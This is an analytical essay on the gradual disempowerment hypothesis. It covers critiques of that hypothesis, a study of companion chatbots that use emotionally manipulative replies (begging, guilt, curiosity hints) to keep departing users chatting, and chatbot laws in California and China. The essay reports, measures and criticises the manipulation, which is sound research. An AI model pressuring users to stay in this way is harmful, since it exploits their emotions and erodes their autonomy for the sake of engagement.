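The gradual disempowerment hypothesis describes how reliance on AI could lead to more reliance. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, examines Kulveit and colleagues' paper on the hypothesis and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He argues that both include only feedback that reinforces the risk and leave out feedback that would slow it, including people's efforts to stop it.

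The translation agency that stops training beginners is an example of reinforcing feedback, because it soon has nobody who can work without AI. Feedback would slow the trend if a mistranslated prescription harmed a patient and hospitals then insisted on human translators, so that the agency had to train beginners again.

The charge is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who mention that governments restrain companies and that societies learn to recognise manipulation. But they say little about organised conflict and, as Jedlička points out, assume that an AI-equipped security force would stop any revolution.

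Jedlička's historical examples only partly support him. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, but he accepts that these revolts often had little lasting effect. He also thinks today's protests against AI are too small to stop it from spreading, though they may grow.

He also draws on psychology to suggest that some people may bond with AI and defend it, while others may feel it limits their freedom and push back. Psychologists call the second response reactance, and researchers have looked for it in an experiment with a companion chatbot.

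### Why reliance grows

Convenience leads people to use AI even without a company's marketing, as the programmers who used it against instructions showed. Social pressure can add to this. A junior lawyer may want to draft contracts herself to learn how, but if she takes four hours and her colleagues finish theirs in one with AI, her manager will notice. None of the studies here measures how many people use AI mainly to keep up with others.

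Companies also earn money from reliance, but what they want from users depends on how they earn it. An app that shows advertisements gains from every extra minute of use, while one that charges a flat monthly fee has to pay for the computing behind each extra message, so it gains mainly when users renew. Companion apps often sell extras too. Lin Jing, a 20-year-old student in Wuhan, spent several hundred yuan a month (100 yuan is about $15) to unlock more advanced interactions with an AI companion, according to Global Times' *New regulations reshaping how people interact with AI companions* (2026).

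A company could also increase reliance without intending to if it followed users' ratings, since Claude's users rated disempowering answers highly.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot as they would to a person, so the app can detect that they are about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six companion apps respond to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations per app, exchanging four pairs of messages with the chatbot before saying goodbye. Two of the researchers then checked the replies for emotional manipulation, such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or would hurt the chatbot by going.

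Manipulation appeared in 59% of replies to farewells on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, used none. The paper's summary reports manipulation in 37% of 1,200 "real farewells", but no real users were leaving. The 37% also excludes Flourish, and the share across all six apps is 31%.

The test doesn't show that the companies designed these replies. On three of the apps, the researchers chatted with popular characters, and on Character.AI users create the characters. A character written as a jealous boyfriend will probably object when someone leaves. Still, a company can check how its characters respond to goodbyes and change the ones that pressure people to stay. Flourish shows that an app can avoid such replies, although, unlike the others, it sells no premium extras.

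The team tested whether such replies keep people talking by having 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and then say goodbye. The researchers randomly assigned Jessie's reply, after which participants could leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read one of the replies, imagined it came from an app they used, and rated how likely they were to stop using it.

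| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
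| Begs the user to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the plain goodbye. The paper's headline figure, a 14-fold increase in engagement, appears to refer to messages. It is so large because people who got a plain goodbye sent almost none. Even the most effective reply kept people less than a minute and a half longer. Participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so someone with a real reason to leave might have ignored the reply.

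Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint. With the other replies, anger explained some of the extra messages, as people told Jessie off. Enjoyment did not explain the effect, and guilt did not either, even when Jessie begged, though people may feel guiltier about leaving a companion they have talked to for a year. Some participants seemed to stay out of politeness. In 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about 43% of participants answered courteously, and three-quarters repeated that they were leaving.

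Begging and coercion made people want to quit the app, as reactance would predict. But the hint, which kept people longest, made them no keener to quit than a plain goodbye did, even though they recognised it as more manipulative. A company that tracked both how long people stayed and whether they wanted to quit would stop the begging and keep the hints, so a backlash could make manipulation subtler but no less common. People might still tire of a hint they get every evening, but a test of a single message can't tell us that.

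### California's two laws

California's first law on companion chatbots took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026). The law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025), covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes chatbots that people use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. General-purpose chatbots probably fall under the law, since people use them for company as well as work.

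For users of any age, companies must make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. They must also have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. For users they know to be minors, they must give a reminder at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps against sexual content. Anyone a company injures by breaking the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

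According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, whatever the user's age. Trade groups including TechNet opposed the bill at that stage. The final law contains no such rule, so it does little about how apps build dependence in adults.

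In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom also vetoed a stricter bill, which would have barred companies from offering chatbots to under-18s unless they could ensure that the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations (Associated Press, *California Governor Signs Laws Aimed at Protecting Kids From Social Media*, 2026). A year later he signed a law for minors that was much more demanding than the one already in force. This gives Jedlička some support, because political pressure grew as the technology spread.

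The new law, called Adam's Law, does address dependence directly. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) has the full text. By default, a child can chat for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot can't send push notifications or draw on earlier conversations (with some exceptions to the memory rule from age 16). Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from:

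- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- using excessive flattery
- expressing romantic interest
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support

These rules target much of what earlier sections described, but they protect only people under 18. A company must either determine its users' ages or treat all of them as children. The second option could also protect adults, but few companies that earn money from long conversations are likely to choose it.

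Most of the duties begin on 1 July 2027, and the first independent audits are due by 2029, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. The new law repeals the old rules for minors, apparently from 1 January 2027. If so, neither the old three-hour reminder nor the new time limits will apply from January through June 2027.

There is no evidence yet on whether either law changes how people use chatbots. From July 2027, companies will have to report how often they refer users to crisis services, but those figures won't show whether anyone has become less dependent.

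### China's rules for adults and children

China's rules go further because many of them also protect adults. Five government bodies published them on 10 April 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and they took effect on 15 July. They cover services that offer "sustained emotional interaction" and exclude tools for work, education and customer service, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026).

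Companies must remind users of the time after two hours of continuous use and intervene when they detect signs of dependence. Their services must not "excessively cater to users" or damage their real relationships, according to a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *‘Like my lover’*. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada yeni tehlike* reports, citing Bloomberg, that the rules also forbid designs that make it hard to end a conversation. This ban could cover the replies that De Freitas and colleagues studied. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other humanlike services.

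Fines are small, at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), or up to twice that when a user is seriously harmed. But regulators can also close a service or stop it from accepting new users, which is a much bigger threat to a large company.

Before the rules took effect, three of the main platforms, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, suspended the features that let users create their own companions. This is the clearest effect of any of these laws so far, but it is a change in what companies offer, and nobody has shown that users became less lonely or saw more of their friends. Many users mourned on social media. Basic conversation, including emotional support, remains available, so people may have become attached to a plainer chatbot instead.

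The few reports about users are mixed. Lin told Global Times, a state-run newspaper, that the reminders help her keep track of time. She did not say that she chats less. A 16-year-old who had used Doubao to pass the time and talk about his problems stopped when Doubao suspended its companion features. Other minors have found ways around the age checks.

Researchers could learn more by comparing people who lost a custom companion in July with similar users who never had one, if data from before the rules were available. The platforms have records of how much people chatted, but not of how often they met their friends.

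The rules require companies to monitor their users' moods to detect dependence. They also ban content that incites subversion of the state. The rules may therefore protect people from a company's influence while giving the government more influence over what an AI can discuss with them.

### Lawsuits and age limits

Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after talking to ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot gave him information about the method he used, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). OpenAI publicly supported the law on the day Newsom signed it.

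A lawsuit can change a product for all its users, because a company that fears paying damages may alter its standard design. But the plaintiff has to show an injury and connect it to the product. A death or a psychiatric emergency can meet that test. A man who has slowly stopped asking his brother for advice has no obvious injury to show a court, and neither does a town where fewer people know how to translate.

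Social media shows how long this route can take. In 2023, a group of states sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, alleging that it had deliberately designed features to addict children. In August 2026, almost twenty years after Facebook opened to the public, Meta settled for up to $18 billion, according to the Associated Press, and agreed to strengthen its protections for children. (Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* describes what appears to be the same settlement, but gives $17.1 billion and a larger number of states.) Chatbot companies may act sooner because they have had an early warning that courts and states will look at addictive design.

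Some companies have set their own limits. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors is stricter than either Californian law in one respect, because parents cannot switch the chat back on. But the ban covers only one company's service, and no one has measured whether the minors who used the chat now spend more time with friends.

| Restraint | Who it protects | What it does about dependence | Measured effect on users |
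|---|---|---|---|
| California's 2025 law | Everyone, with extra rules for known minors | Break reminders for minors | None yet |
| Adam's Law | Under-18s | Limits time, memory, flattery and emotional reliance | Main duties not yet in force |
| China's rules | Everyone, with extra rules for minors | Bans designs that encourage it and requires intervention | None yet, though companies withdrew features |
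| Lawsuits | Mainly people with a provable injury | May change the design | None yet for companion chatbots |
| Character.AI's age limit | Under-18s | Removes open-ended chat | Distress among some users |

Except for China's rules, these restraints do little to reduce ordinary dependence among adults. California also imposed a four-year ban on toys with chatbots for children under 16, and the UK has announced a minimum age of 18 for chatbots with romantic or sexual content. Politicians find it easier to agree on protecting children, and many adults would object to a two-hour limit on their own conversations.

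### People who say no

Much of the resistance to AI comes from individual choices rather than laws or protests. About half of US adults don't use chatbots, often because they aren't interested, and about a quarter of the Character.AI users who answered a second survey had quit. In most surveys, few shoppers say they would let an AI agent buy something without their approval.

These habits slow the spread of AI, but they may not last. Someone with no interest in chatbots this year may need one next year to apply for a job or contact a bank. People who stop using one AI companion may start using another. And preferring human company doesn't help someone whose friends have become harder to reach.

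In a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, however, over 20% said they would rather talk to AI than to other people and wanted no human conversation, according to Xinhua. Its report doesn't make clear whether this is 20% of all the children surveyed or only of those who had used AI. Some may also have answered in a passing mood, such as after a quarrel with their parents, and still spend time with friends.

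People who are attached to AI can organise too. Users who protested against losing GPT-4o, and users in China who mourned their companions, wanted fewer restrictions on AI or more say over their own companions. Jedlička expects workers and businesses that depend on the AI industry to form a bloc that defends it. Devoted users could join that bloc, so attachment to AI could create political support for it as well as opposition.

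A preference for human work has more effect when workers can act on it together. Jedlička's example is the American screenwriters' union, which in 2023 demanded rules on the use of AI. He points out that AI now threatens skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers were. But if AI can write the scripts, a writers' strike loses its force, just as a miners' strike does once machines have replaced the miners. Losing bargaining power would not end all resistance, because writers could still vote and audiences could still refuse to watch.

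### Whether competition wears resistance down

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that ordinary safeguards would delay but not prevent the loss of human control. He imagines a future in which highly capable AI helps governments distribute money and attention. Officials deal with visible crises, neglect slow problems, and come to treat human deliberation as a wasteful delay. As they bypass it more often, fewer people remain who could challenge the AI's decisions.

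In Sahoo's simulation, human institutions lose the ability to recover after 15 to 20 years without safeguards and after 25 to 35 years with them. The safeguards include procedures for contesting decisions and rules that direct attention to problems with a large impact. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions about institutions, so they are not a forecast. If they were right, the extra decade or more would give people time to introduce stronger protections. Sahoo proposes some, such as budgets reserved for long-term problems, which politicians could not easily spend on other things, and decisions that people would have to deliberate on themselves.

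There is already some support for his argument that visible tragedies lead to action sooner than slow losses do. California named its strictest chatbot law after a boy who died, but it has no comparable law about people gradually losing the ability to write or to check a machine's work. Politicians are therefore likely to miss gradual disempowerment if it happens.

Competition could weaken voluntary restraint in a similar way. Suppose two companion apps both stop hinting at secrets when users leave. If one starts again, its users spend more time on it, and evidence from De Freitas and colleagues suggests it may lose few of them. The other app's company then has a reason to do the same. A law can prevent this by binding both companies, as long as regulators enforce it and users can't easily switch to an app from abroad.

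Competition between countries is harder to control, but its strength depends on which uses of AI they restrict. A country that bans AI girlfriends gives its rivals little advantage, while one that slows the use of AI in its factories, offices or army might fall behind. The Californian and Chinese laws both exempt many tools for work, so they restrict AI where competition is weakest rather than where Kulveit and colleagues expect the most important loss of human influence.

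Jedlička could answer that serious conflict over jobs has not begun yet, and that rules for work may follow when it does. He also expects countries to take different paths because their institutions differ. If a few countries kept people in important roles, they would preserve skills that others had lost and show that going back was possible.

But his framework is meant to widen the range of futures people consider, and it doesn't predict which will happen. He accepts that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupts it, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. His view is therefore hard to test, since it is compatible with both ten years without serious resistance and a general strike next spring.
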